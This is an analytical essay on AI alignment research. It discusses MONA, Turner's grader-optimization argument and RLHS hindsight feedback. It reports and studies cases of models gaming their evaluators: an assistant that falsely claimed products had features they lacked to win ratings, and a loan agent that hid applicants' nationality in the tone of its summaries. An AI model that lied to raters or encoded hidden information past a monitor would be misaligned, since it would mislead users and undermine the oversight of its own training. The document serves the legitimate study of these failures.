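Filan (2025) answered Lindner with an admittedly unrealistic story. An AI that designs chemicals finds by chance one that is mildly toxic and makes people feel good. The overseer foresees happily approving of the chemical later, and so approves of it now. Slightly more toxic versions get slightly more approval, so the planner moves in small steps toward more toxic chemicals. Lindner did not object to the logic, but replied that in this story the outcome reward is leaking into the approval, and that how much it leaks depends on how designers construct the approval.

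We also cannot infer much from the horizon alone. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which a planner that optimises one step ahead earns the maximum of 91, while one that optimises two steps ahead ends with −91. The short-sighted planner succeeds by luck, because the action that looks good immediately is also the best in the long run. A short-sighted planner can reach a hack by the same sort of luck.

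Shah and Ngo agree that myopic training need not produce a system that thinks myopically. A planner that receives Q* as its score does well by working out Q*, which may involve planning many steps ahead.

### Collecting berries

Ngo challenged Shah's small-errors argument with the example of a machine that collects berries. He granted that a simple reward for berries gives the machine reasons to gain power. But if the overseer instead approves of each action to the extent that it is likely to lead to more berries, and forecasts well, then acquiring land, money and influence earns approval, because all of these lead to more berries. The approval rule is as simple as the reward, and it gives the machine the same reasons to gain power.

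Shah answered that an overseer who saw the machine trying to take over the world would disapprove. Ngo replied that someone assigning rewards could notice and punish the same behaviour. Shah broadly accepted the parallel, but he thinks people are better at approving actions than at assigning rewards. Ngo allowed that this might be true where people already know what they want the machine to do. But a planner is most valuable when it finds strategies that nobody had thought of, and then people do not know how good each action is until they have predicted its results.

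Shah denies that people usually judge in this way. He points out that most people reject the idea of killing one patient to save five others with the organs, and he doubts that they get there by predicting outcomes. If they judged by the predicted number of lives saved, they would approve of the killing. The overseer who rejects plan B, the new reporting rule, is doing something similar. Both examples show that people can rule out a step without forecasting its results. But training a capable planner also requires choosing the most useful of fifty unfamiliar, harmless-looking steps, and the examples leave open whether people can do that without forecasting.

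The exchange also produced a compromise that Ngo calls semi-myopia, in which the overseer watches the whole task before approving or disapproving of each action. In his example, an agent sends an email. Under fully myopic training, the overseer has to rate the email at once. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can rate it 0 and reward the agent later, when the reply shows how good the email was. Under semi-myopia, the overseer waits for the reply and then rates the email.

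Waiting to rate the steps makes rating far easier, but it also brings back the incentive to manipulate the overseer. If the first ten steps manipulate the overseer into admiring the result, an overseer who looks back will approve of all ten, which repeats the calculation that the training algorithm would have done. Shah accepted that anyone worried about manipulation over some number of steps should give the ratings before that many steps have passed. Ngo agreed that semi-myopia loses less performance but is more open to manipulation. Ngo maintains that rating early does not solve the problem, because an overseer who foresees the admirable result will approve of the ten steps in advance.

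### Six ways to construct approval

MONA's ban on observing results excludes semi-myopia but allows forecasts, and Farquhar and colleagues distinguish several kinds. They list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| Construction | How the overseer arrives at the approval | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecast of the overseer's own continuation | Imagines finishing the task personally and asks whether the action would help | The overseer rejects good plans that only the planner could finish |
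| 2. Forecast of the action's value | Assumes that the planner will continue, without seeing what it does next | The overseer may misjudge the action |
| 3. Delegation to a stronger predictor | Asks a prediction market or a research team for one of the forecasts above | The predictor may foresee a high score and not mention the trick behind it |
| 4. Simulation with the overseer continuing | Finishes the task in an accurate simulator, or in reality, and uses the reward | The planner may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
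| 5. Simulation with the planner continuing | Lets the planner finish in a simulator and scores the result | The planner can use any hack that also works in the simulator |
| 6. Recreating reinforcement learning | Lets the planner finish in reality and assigns credit as the usual algorithm would | Everything that outcome grading allows |

They expect the second construction to be right in many cases, because people can often recognise a good plan they could not have written. They used it in their main experiments.

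Delegation is the item on their list to which Ngo's argument applies. In the loan task, the planner hides the applicant's nationality in its summary so that it can make a more profitable decision later. Suppose the overseer opens a prediction market on the planner's final score. Some traders notice the hidden nationality and bet, correctly, that the score will be high. The overseer sees only the price and approves the summary. MONA still limits the planner to strategies that somebody understands, but now the traders understand them instead of the overseer, who has to worry about whether the traders' interests match its own.

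Lindner told Filan that such a market might still work if every trader were as unsuspecting as the overseer, but might fail if some suspected more than the overseer does. Markets pay traders for seeing what others miss, so a market worth consulting will probably include some who suspect more. A single outcome predictor that has learned from many past cases poses much the same problem, since it may have learned patterns the overseer misses.

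The fourth construction is less safe than it sounds, even if the overseer is honest. In the testing example, an honest programmer's code would probably pass easy tests more often than thorough ones, perhaps at a rate of 0.9. An overseer who took over after each set of tests would then report a total of 1.9 for the easy tests and 1.6 for the thorough ones, and the planner would learn to write easy tests even though nobody cheated at the second step. The overseer's honesty protects only against hacks whose later steps an honest person would refuse to take.

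The causal diagram behind Theorem 3.1 cannot produce this ranking, because neither a forecast nor a simulation adds an arrow to it. The ranking depends on whether the person giving approval understands why the step will score well, which the diagram leaves out.

In 2025, about three months after the paper appeared, the MONA team said this outright. Non-myopic approval means asking a person whether an action is likely to lead to good consequences. The team wrote that the person therefore cannot use a highly accurate simulator or something like a prediction market to see the future and rate the result, because that would bring back the incentive for multi-step hacks. The paper had listed prediction markets among the possible sources of approval, along with the warning about traders. So MONA's designers and their critic agree about accurate forecasts that the overseer accepts without examining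 their basis.

The pilot in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* aims to explore the range between these constructions, but it provides little evidence about this kind of forecast. Its learned approver has two classifiers, one predicting the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of the hack, and the approval is the first probability minus the second. The approver therefore penalises the planner for behaviour it has learned from examples to count as cheating. A predictor of recorded injuries has no classifier for cheating. The best run with learned approval showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with the perfect approver. That run had 1,536 training steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million.

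### What the two sides still dispute

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, concluded from the exchange between Ngo and Shah that calling training myopic based on superficial features means little, since a far-sighted evaluator can pass its foresight to a short-sighted learner. The behavior of evaluators with limited foresight remains in dispute. Ngo argues that if an overseer cannot predict a planner's later outputs in enough detail to foresee how they will manipulate people, it also cannot reward any plan that depends on outputs of that much detail. To reward a planner for making the right nuts and bolts for a rocket, the overseer has to know months ahead which ones the rocket will need. Engineering usually depends on exact details more than persuasion does, so an overseer with enough foresight to supervise the rocket probably has enough to imagine the propaganda and be swayed by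 it.

This probably overstates how much foresight engineering needs. An engineer approves a bolt from its rated load and a safety margin, without predicting how the launch will go. Standards and specifications exist partly so that people can judge a component without predicting everything that will happen to it. Where a task divides into parts that can be judged this way, an overseer can approve good steps while foreseeing very little, and MONA's preferred construction looks workable.

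Other tasks are harder to divide up. Filan's example is a planner that sets up a company, or writes a program, to pursue some goal on its behalf. The overseer reads the instructions, sees that they name the right goal, and correctly expects the company to reach it, but cannot tell how. Lindner answered that the overseer has in effect brought the outcome signal forward. He said designers have to avoid this, but that he has no general method for doing so. Long projects ordinarily involve handing work to others, so Ngo's argument is stronger here than it is for bolts.

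Evan Hubinger, who commented on Ngo's draft, proposed scoring the planner by how closely its output matches what a capable overseer would have produced, which avoids forecasting the planner's actions. A manipulative paragraph then gets no credit for its effect on readers. Ngo accepted that his argument does not apply to this kind of training, but doubted that such training would compete with other methods.

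Farquhar and colleagues leave mapping the six constructions in a realistic setting to later work. Their test-writing task would be a reasonable place to start. An experimenter could add an accurate forecast of the final pass rate to the rating of the tests, weaken the forecast in stages, and check each time whether the planner still learns to solve the problems and whether it writes easy tests. Ngo's argument implies that at every stage the planner would do both or neither. The existing result counts against him for a task of two steps, because a rater that made no explicit forecast produced good tests and better code than ordinary reinforcement learning. But his claim is about tasks with hundreds of steps, where a rater's taste in tests would help much less.

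## The view that the fault lies in searching for plans an evaluator will score highly

Ngo's argument is strongest when the evaluator's forecasts are right. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, is more worried about a planner that looks for the evaluator's errors. In *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), he argued that any planner that aims at high evaluations has a reason to do this. His argument applies whether the scores come from a forecast or from a wise person's opinion.

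### Wanting diamonds and wanting a high rating

Turner's example is an AI that is supposed to make an enormous number of diamonds. Its designers train an actor (the planner) to propose plans and a grader (the evaluator) to judge how many diamonds each plan will produce. They have to build a good enough grader and get the actor to seek the plans that the grader rates most highly.

Turner objects that the trouble starts with success at the second task, because the actor then cares about the grader's number. It will make diamonds as long as that is the best way to get a high number, but it would prefer a plan that confuses the grader into giving a huge one. Turner calls this grader-optimization, meaning that the planner mainly aims to find plans the evaluator will score highly.

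Every goal may miss its target slightly, but Turner thinks that seeking high ratings is a more serious error. He compares two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink diamonds and the other white. If both became superintelligent, he expects that they would still make diamonds, but that a superintelligent AI seeking high diamond ratings would not. High ratings indicate diamonds only among plans that the grader judges well, and a more capable planner can find plans that the grader misjudges.

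Turner also tells a story about a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well (value-child), or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well (evaluation-child). The two children act alike at first, but then evaluation-child learns more about how his mother judges. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she slightly overrates plans that involve the gym, and he starts spending more time there and less on his work. When he is cleverer still, he discovers that an odd pattern of scribbles on a blackboard would make her give a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

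Evaluation-child never interferes with his mother, because he consults only his own model of her. Turner stresses that the grader need not exist at all, since a planner could aim at whatever rating Albert Einstein would have given. Scoring plans in advance therefore doesn't answer Turner's objection, because it stops a planner from altering its score later, a kind of tampering that evaluation-child doesn't attempt. An older remedy for tampering has the agent judge every possible future with its current evaluator, so that modifying the evaluator doesn't raise a future's score. Evaluation-child already judges futures this way, and he still looks for the ones his mother would overrate.

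Turner thinks his argument also rules out Christiano's approval-directed agents. Christiano had expected that if such an agent was cleverer than its overseer assumed, the only problem would be some unused cleverness, which trial and error could fix. Turner expects the agent to find actions that mislead the overseer. He grants that an agent choosing from a handful of simple actions has few ways to do this, and that there are far fewer single actions than whole plans. But he thinks an action as rich as three paragraphs of English gives the agent many ways to mislead. MONA's steps in the language-model tasks were pieces of writing or code, so this concern applies to them too.

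Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the grader is reasonably smarter. More hopeful people usually say that checking a plan is easier than devising one. Turner answers that checking is no longer easier when the planner knows how the grader works and writes plans to mislead it. His answer is weaker if the overseer can reject a plan for being hard to follow, although a misleading plan may be easy to follow.

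### Planning without chasing ratings

Turner says that he isn't objecting to planning itself, which always involves judging plans somehow. Someone who thinks of a few plans, rates each by gut feeling and picks the best is using the rating to choose, but isn't trying to obtain a high rating. Turner illustrates the difference with two versions of a man called Bill. One finds his workshop broken into and his diamonds gone, and tries to work out how to get them back. Only the other is a grader-optimizer, because he just wants to believe that he has diamonds, and studies psychology and neuroscience to deceive himself better.

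Before school, value-child's friends start talking about a computer game. He predicts that the conversation will distract him in his maths class, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and walks away. Turner argues that a planner that wants diamonds can apply this ordinary kind of foresight to its own thinking. It can predict that searching through every conceivable plan would turn up some that fool it, and that carrying those out would produce few diamonds, so it has a reason not to search that way.

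Turner doesn't claim that this makes value-child safe from error. One correspondent imagined value-child reading popular neuroscience, deciding that brain surgery would make him work harder, asking a friend to operate, and dying. Turner agreed that this could happen, but value-child would be making a mistake he was trying to avoid, whereas evaluation-child looks for mistakes in his mother's judgement.

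### When the evaluator has two parts

In the comments on Turner's essay, Charles Foster considered an evaluator made of an outcome predictor and a rule for scoring outcomes. If f(p) is the predicted outcome of plan p and U is the scoring rule, the evaluator gives the plan the score U(f(p)). One planner might want this score to be high, while another might want a high U(o(p)), the score of the outcome o(p) that would actually happen.

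The outcome-seeking planner treats the scoring rule as correct by definition and the predictor as an instrument that may be wrong. If it suspects that the predictor overrates plans with familiar paperwork, it will discount those plans. A score-seeking planner with the same suspicion has a reason to include familiar paperwork in its next plan. Foster concluded that an outcome-seeking planner is not a grader-optimizer, because it is not trying to propose highly rated plans.

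The city's three plans for reducing road injuries show how these motives differ. Suppose the planner knows the true reduction in injuries, the recorded reduction and the flawed predictor's forecast for each plan.

| What the planner wants | A: rebuild junctions | B: change the reporting rule | C: resemble past successes | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A high forecast | 20 | 45 | 60 | C |
| A large cut in the register | 20 | 45 | 5 | B |
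| Fewer people hurt | 20 | 0 | 5 | A |

A planner that cares about real outcomes avoids plan C. It avoids plan B only if the scoring rule concerns injuries. If the scoring rule concerns the register, the planner can care about real outcomes and still change the reporting rule. Foster's distinction deals with errors in the predictor but not with a scoring rule that measures the wrong thing.

Designers also cannot get an outcome-seeking planner simply by training on the score U(f(p)). Outcome-seeking and score-seeking planners get the same scores where the predictor is right, but the score-seeking planner scores higher where the predictor is wrong and the planner has detected the error. Anyone who wants an outcome-seeking planner therefore has to explain what would make it seek outcomes rather than scores.

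### Shah's replies

In his replies to Turner's essay, Rohin Shah called the argument important for a system that searches a large space of plans and carries out the one with the highest score. But he did not accept that people should therefore build something else, because the alternative has a similar problem. Any capable AI has to select strongly among plans, and information about what is good has to come from people. If errors enter that information along the way, a planner that seeks high ratings fools its evaluator, and a planner with its own values has the wrong values.

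His example is "almost-value-child", who values difficult challenges instead of hard work, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, trainers who want an AI to produce diamonds might mistakenly reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, and so teach it to want pictures.

Turner answered that values don't have to be exact. He imagines a value that controls all his decisions whenever someone shows him a certain QR code and is otherwise inactive. His life would probably turn out much the same, because he wouldn't be searching for that code. A grader's errors matter more when the actor is searching for the plan it misjudges. Shah replied that he was worried about a planner that values the wrong object, such as one that learned to like clear rocks and later fills the universe with quartz, and not about a value with a missing piece. He added that a grader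 doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the actor can't exploit its errors. Both points seem right. Turner is persuasive about incomplete values, but his answer doesn't help with a planner that learned from the injury register to want low counts.

Shah also denied that considering only a few plans is safe in itself. A realistic planner may compare only two or three, but it doesn't pick them at random, so it matters how it came up with them. Shah thinks the planner would be meaningfully safer in the medium term if its plans closely resembled ones people have already tried, but eventually people will want new plans. If the plans come from a safe set, somebody has to specify that set. If the plans weren't strongly selected, the planner probably isn't very capable.

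Turner wrote a short program to illustrate a planner that values diamonds. The program samples five changes to its current plan, predicts the consequences of each, and keeps a change if it raises the predicted number of diamonds. It repeats this until no change helps. Shah said that this looked like an ordinary search against an evaluator. Turner replied that the planner also differs in which changes it considers. A planner with a history of rewards for high grades will have learned to propose studying the grader's code, while one with a history of rewards for diamonds will propose things to do with diamonds. Shah agreed, but pointed out that the safety would then come from the history of rewards, which Turner's comparison of motives had left out.

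Foster argued for Turner's side that grader-optimization needs both an evaluator that the planner can't exploit and a planner that wants high ratings from it, whereas the alternative needs only a planner that wants the right thing. Shah thought that the two approaches share one difficulty. To teach a planner the right values, trainers have to judge its plans accurately during training, or they will reward the wrong ones. Once they can do that, they have a robust evaluator. He admitted that this argument was loose, and conceded much of Turner's claim, by allowing that an 80% solution might be enough to instil values while restraining a grader-optimizer needs 99%.

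Shah thinks an evaluation can be accurate even if overseers can't work out a plan's exact consequences, as long as they can see that the AI made the plan to achieve their goals in the normal way. He also wants the evaluator to have both the plan and the reasoning behind it. For example, an instruction to synthesise a particular DNA sequence and release it in a pond means little to someone who doesn't know what the sequence is for.

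By the end, Foster and Shah agreed that neither design was obviously better. Foster still leaned towards planners with their own values. If Shah had to choose, he would use grader-optimizers for work where people don't yet know what they want, such as help with philosophy, because nobody has to settle a grader-optimizer's values in advance.

### Motives and selection

Turner uses "grader-optimization" to describe what a finished planner is trying to do, and he says explicitly that it doesn't describe giving a planner scores during training. Training on high scores strengthens whatever habits produced them, and a planner can acquire those habits without wanting scores. Turner told Shah that he thought "we thankfully won't get" grader-optimizers from methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Shah also expected most systems in the near to medium term to pursue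 direct goals. So the argument about motives applies to MONA, or to a city that trains its planner on forecasts, only if the training produces a planner that wants the score.

Choosing plans by score can exploit a predictor's errors even if the planner has no such motive and doesn't know the predictor exists. Suppose that one draft in a hundred resembles past successes in the way plan C does, and that the city carries out whichever draft its predictor scores highest. With three drafts, the chance that at least one is like plan C is about 3%, and with a hundred it is about 63%. If the city also trains the planner on these scores, later drafts will contain more plans like C, so even choosing among three becomes risky.

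The planner's motive affects what happens when the city repairs the predictor. If the planner only has a habit of copying old paperwork, the city can correct the forecast for such plans and train the habit away. A planner that aims for high scores will look for other errors, including ones that never came up in training, and may use anything it knows about how the predictor works.

In a later comment, a reader separated two ideas that he thought Turner had run together. One is that an AI does whatever its internal evaluator rates highly, which is true of almost anything that makes choices. The other is that the AI thinks about how to get a high rating, as a hedonist thinks about pleasure. Turner did not disagree and said he had no objection to the first idea. When Turner reread the essay, he still thought it a "medium-sized insight" about agents, including people on occasion and perhaps language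 models trained or prompted to act as agents.

In the exchange, Shah preferred to supervise training with a robust evaluator and accept whatever motives result. MONA fits that approach, and its theorem does not determine which motive a trained planner will have. A city could test for the motive after training by replacing the predictor with one that has different known flaws, telling the planner about them, and seeing whether its proposals start to exploit them. A planner that wants fewer people hurt would have no reason to change its plans.

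## Whether the evaluator should be shown simulated consequences

MONA's designers do not want an overseer to see an accurate simulation of a step's results before approving the step. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recommend almost exactly that in *RLHS*. They argue that an AI can mislead an evaluator who has to guess the future, and that simulating what happens next corrects the guess. Both groups call feedback "foresight" when the evaluator relies on expectations and "hindsight" when the evaluator has first seen a result, real or simulated. Hindsight feedback on a simulated result is still advance evaluation, since nobody has carried out the plan yet.

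### Advice that pleases and then disappoints

Chatbots are commonly trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate responses and training favours the ones they prefer. Liang and colleagues point out that the value of advice depends on what the user does with it. A shopping assistant that oversells a television gets a good rating at the end of the chat, before the customer has taken the television home and found out what it is really like. The rating measures the customer's expectations, which the assistant can raise by lying.

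They express this as two ways of estimating the value of a conversation. Let z be the customer's state of mind afterwards, s the true state of the world, and U(s, z) the benefit the customer can expect when acting on z in world s. Then

foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the customer's beliefs

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from a world model's beliefs

A world model simulates how events will unfold. In both formulas the assistant's words affect what the customer does, as good advice should. In the foresight value they also affect what the customer believes about the television. They cannot affect the world model's beliefs as long as it does not receive the conversation. If the world model is a language model, that means leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

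Liang and colleagues tested the idea on shopping, restaurant recommendations and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and the shop has three televisions. The assistant can see the price and eight features of each, some marked as unspecified, but the customer has to ask about the features. After the chat, a simulated customer buys one television or none. The world model then simulates whether the purchase met the requirement, and a simulated judge compares the service of two shops. The main version, partial hindsight, reveals only how the customer's own purchase turned out, while oracle hindsight reveals everything.

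Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B served as the assistants, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the judge and the world model. Each task supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, whereas PPO trains it against a learned reward model.

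| Feedback | Training method | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Immediate | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but got very bad advice. The lowest possible utility for a customer is −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of them bought something without the feature they needed. The assistant had learned to claim features that the products lacked. Partial hindsight made it much more truthful, but the utility of 0.18 was still far below the maximum of 1.

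The benefit also carried over to other tasks. After training with hindsight feedback on shopping conversations alone, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.50 on the hallucination questions of TrustLLM, a test of trustworthiness, compared with 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.44 before either kind of training.

Simulated customers might not behave like real ones, so the team recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping task with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants chatted with the assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

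| Assistant learned from | First rating | Rating after the result | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

People rated the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that on-the-spot ratings don't distinguish honest from dishonest advice. But people judged only the finished assistants, and all the training feedback came from Llama-3.1-70B. In a separate check on ten scenarios, the model's choice of the better shop matched the majority of 30 participants every time, and its purchases matched theirs 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the agreement is encouraging for a task this simple.

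Liang and colleagues report a weakness in partial hindsight. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, at the lowest price. Both options had them, A for $950 and B for $770. The assistant trained on partial hindsight said that only A met the requirement, and the customer bought it. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, but the statement was also false. The simulated result could not expose the falsehood, because it showed the customer only that A had adjustable racks. So an assistant that learns from simulated results can still gain by lying about anything the simulation leaves out.

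### Errors that the AI cannot distort

A theorem accompanies the experiments. It assumes an evaluator who usually prefers the better of two outcomes and makes fewer mistakes when the gap between them is larger. If the evaluator sees N steps of the future, the gap that the evaluator perceives differs from the full long-term gap by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 when the evaluator sees nothing beyond the interaction, about 1.1 after 20 simulated steps, and less than 0.05 after 50. Enough hindsight therefore brings the evaluator as close as desired to someone who sees every consequence. But the theorem limits only the error from stopping the simulation early, not the error from a simulation that gets events wrong or an evaluator who rewards the wrong thing.

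Liang and colleagues argue separately that a world model may contain inaccuracies, but these do not depend on what the assistant tells the user, so "the AI has no incentive to distort them". They also make this claim in the paper's abstract, where they write that the result holds when the outcomes come from the AI's own world model.

This is correct, but an assistant can still benefit from an error without influencing it. Suppose the world model always reports that a television with unspecified resolution turned out to be 8K. The assistant cannot cause this error or make it worse, but it can learn to recommend these televisions because the simulated customers who buy them are satisfied. The safeguard protects the customer's beliefs from the assistant's influence but not the customer's choice, because the simulation has to follow whatever the customer chooses.

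*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a related theorem on systems that answer questions about something their evaluator cannot observe. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every robustly capable system will learn to reproduce the evaluator's judgements, including the mistakes, instead of answering honestly. The theorem does not transfer directly to a shopping assistant, which gives advice rather than answers to test questions. But the assistant could likewise go wrong without any tampering if the evaluator's errors are regular enough to learn.

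One RLHS experiment replaced the large world model with the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B, which simulates outcomes less accurately. With PPO, satisfaction rose from 0.41 to 0.49 and true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12. An assistant exploiting a weaker simulator would produce this pattern, but the fall in utility is barely larger than the reported uncertainty. The result mainly shows that even a poor simulator is much better than none in this task.

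The simulated person may also behave differently from a real one. El and Zou (2025) note in *Moloch's Bargain* that a growing body of work finds promise in optimizing language models with simulated users. But *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports that language models told to act as students with a particular misconception abandoned it when they received feedback and solved the problem afresh. Feedback aimed at the misconception had almost no more effect than feedback aimed at a different one, and models that were better at solving problems simulated students less faithfully. This hardly matters for RLHS as tested, because a shopper cannot work out a television's hidden features by reasoning. It would matter for medical advice, where a simulated patient might see through a misleading answer that a real one would follow.

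### A frozen model that finishes the loan

Farquhar and colleagues tested simulated results on MONA's loan task, in which a model summarises an application without the applicant's nationality and then decides from the summary alone. In the main experiment, another model rated the summary directly. They compared this with what they call grounded approval. They kept training myopic, but gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it make the loan decision, and used the score for that decision as the approval for the summary.

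The team chose this arrangement because it resembles decoupled approval and removes any incentive for the agent to coordinate with its own future self. But the agent could still coordinate with the frozen model, and it quickly learned to. It conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model accepted or rejected the application accordingly. When the team changed only the nationality in an application, the decisions changed too. This did not happen when another model rated the summaries.

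An example from the agent trained with ordinary RL shows how simple such a code can be. The applicant, a teacher, earns $61,468 a year and spends $61,113. When the application describes her as Welsh, the agent's summary mentions her very low debt-to-income ratio as a strength, but when it describes her as English, the agent warns that she has very little disposable income and needs careful consideration. In other cases the agent made a fairly good applicant look worse by dwelling on information missing from every application, such as credit history. A reader who saw only one of these summaries would have little reason to suspect anything.

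The frozen model was not conspiring with anyone. It read a gloomy summary and turned the applicant down, as many loan officers would. The payoff comes from the task's biased labels, which always favour accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones. If the tone sways the frozen model to the labelled decision with probability q, the average is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

This exceeds 0.4, the maximum for an agent that ignores nationality, when q is above 0.7, so even an unreliable code is worth using. Grounded approval is the fourth of MONA's six ways to construct approval. The experiment supports the warning that a planner may nudge whoever finishes the task.

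### How both results can hold

Farquhar and colleagues responded directly to RLHS. They classify telling users what they want to hear, the problem that Liang and colleagues address, as single-step reward hacking. They are more concerned with hacks that take several steps, and they regard grounded approval as a concrete example of hindsight feedback failing against them. For future superhuman systems, they consider it safer to keep foresight feedback and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as scalable oversight, which gives evaluators tools and assistance for judging difficult work.

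The number of steps does explain part of the difference. A lie about a television is complete once the assistant tells it, and simulating the purchase exposes it. A slanted summary has no effect until someone bases a decision on it. If the evaluator is shown that decision, the training signal reflects how well the slant works.

But the loan result is less clearly a multi-step hack than this reply suggests. In the grounded test, the agent performs only one step of the trick, writing the summary, and the frozen model performs the other. Farquhar and colleagues call the ordinary RL agent's early strategy, which worked in much the same way, essentially single-step. The two experiments differ more sharply in how they define a good result. RLHS measures whether customers got the feature they needed, which is what everyone wants from a shopping assistant, while the loan task measures whether the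 decision matched a biased label. Hindsight provides more information about results in both cases, but that information is harmful when the measure rewards discrimination.

The experiments also differ in what the evaluator can see. In RLHS, a judge sees the conversation and what happened afterwards, while grounded approval returns only a number. A person who watched the simulated loan decision would probably not do much better, since rejecting an English applicant looks ordinary. They would notice the problem if the simulation ran each application twice, once with the nationality changed, which is how the researchers detected it. A simulation can reveal some tricks, but only if someone knows which comparison to ask for.

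RLHS also leaves out an important alternative to hindsight, which is to let raters check the assistant's claims. Its immediate ratings come from customers who cannot do this. A rater with the shop's product sheet would catch the false claim about 8K resolution before anyone bought anything, with no simulation of the future, because the simulated consequence only reveals a fact that was already true during the chat. So the experiments show that evaluators need information the assistant does not control, but not that it has to be about the future. Simulation would be easier to justify for questions that nobody can look up, such as whether a course will lead to a job, but the world model is also more likely to be wrong about those.

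Liang and colleagues expect hindsight simulation to work better as world models become more accurate, and they stress that the models need to be capable but not necessarily aligned with human interests. In MONA's ranking, by contrast, an accurate simulator is a reason for concern. Each view seems right for the measure its proponents have in mind. A better simulator brings the evaluator closer to whatever the score reflects, whether that is the customer's real experience or the biased label.

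Liang and colleagues come closest to the concern behind MONA in their list of limitations. They write that a simple simulated query may not be enough for some real situations that involve complex, multi-stage processes, and they suggest simulations that adapt as events unfold. These would represent a long process more accurately to the evaluator, but they would not help with a measure that rewards the wrong outcome.

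Liang, Hu and colleagues do not seem to have replied to MONA. The 2025 version of their paper does not cite it, and the abstract of the conference version, *RLHS* (July 2026), makes the same claim about world models without mentioning MONA's objection. Nobody seems to have independently replicated either experiment by October 2026. The MONA team reported in 2025 that Arditi and colleagues had found models encoding nationality in a variant of the loan task even without a monitor, but that finding concerns reward for using nationality, not approval from a frozen model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* covers only the grid game.

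### One task with both kinds of trick

A single task could test both claims if it allowed a lie within one step and a trick spread across two, and if the experimenter could switch between a faithful and a flawed measure of the outcome. The shopping task needs only a small change to meet these conditions. Suppose the assistant buys a television for the customer. In the first step, it writes down the customer's requirements. In the second, it either buys a set or declines to, and reports to the customer. Some customers want an 8K set, and the shop has none.

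In the lie, the assistant buys a 4K set and tells the customer that it is 8K. In the trick, it writes "high resolution" in its note and then buys a 4K set, which satisfies the note. The faithful measure compares the purchase with the customer's own words, while the flawed measure compares it with the assistant's note. All the training would be myopic, and in the simulated condition a frozen model would finish the task after the first step.

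| What the evaluator sees | Faithful measure | Flawed measure |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's words | Lies | Lies |
| The words and the product sheet | Neither | Neither |
| The words and a simulated result | Neither | Vague notes, and lies go unexposed |

The measure affects only the last row, because the other evaluators never see a result. An additional run with ordinary RL and the flawed measure would show whether the assistant can learn the trick at all. If no vague notes appeared in the bottom right cell, MONA's objection to hindsight would seem to apply only to loans. If the product sheet were as effective as the simulation at removing lies, the case for simulation would be limited to questions that no document answers.

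Real measures are neither wholly faithful nor wholly flawed, so the experimenter should also vary how often the flawed check applies. Suppose it applies to a fraction f of the customers whom the shop cannot satisfy. An honest note leads to no purchase and a score of 0. A vague note scores 1 when the flawed check applies and −1 when the faithful one does, for an average of

f × 1 + (1 − f) × (−1) = 2f − 1

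When the assistant cannot tell which check a customer will get, the trick helps it on average only if the measure is wrong more than half the time, which suggests that hindsight could work even with a fairly bad measure. If the assistant can tell, it will write vague notes for exactly the customers whose purchases will get the flawed check, and the trick benefits it however rare those customers are. The loan agent could always tell, since every application stated the nationality.

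## Whether an evaluator trained on past results brings the pressure back

The models that simulated television purchases and loan decisions stayed the same while the planners trained against them. A city would probably update its outcome predictor over the years, since every finished plan shows how wrong the forecast was. Reinforcement learning has long used evaluators that learn from results as they come in, so a score given before an outcome can still depend on earlier outcomes.

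### How a critic learns

After each step, a critic's update rule computes an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Textbooks call δ the temporal-difference error. Actor-critic methods use it to train both the critic and the actor, which is the policy. Training adds a fraction of δ to the critic's estimate for s, and makes the actor more likely to repeat the action if δ is positive and less likely if δ is negative.

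The planner can either rebuild junctions in January, for a recorded cut of 20, or move the injury register so that the roads department can narrow its definition in June. The critic's starting estimates are 20 from January onwards and 0 once the register has moved. There is no discounting, and each correction covers half the error. When the planner first moves the register, δ is 0 + 0 − 20 = −20, and training discourages the move. But if the random variation that training relies on leads the planner to narrow the definition that June, the register shows a cut of 45. The error is then 45, and the critic's estimate for a moved register rises from 0 to 22.5. If we hold the January estimate at 20 for simplicity, δ for the next move is 22.5 − 20 = 2.5, and after another such June it is 13.75.

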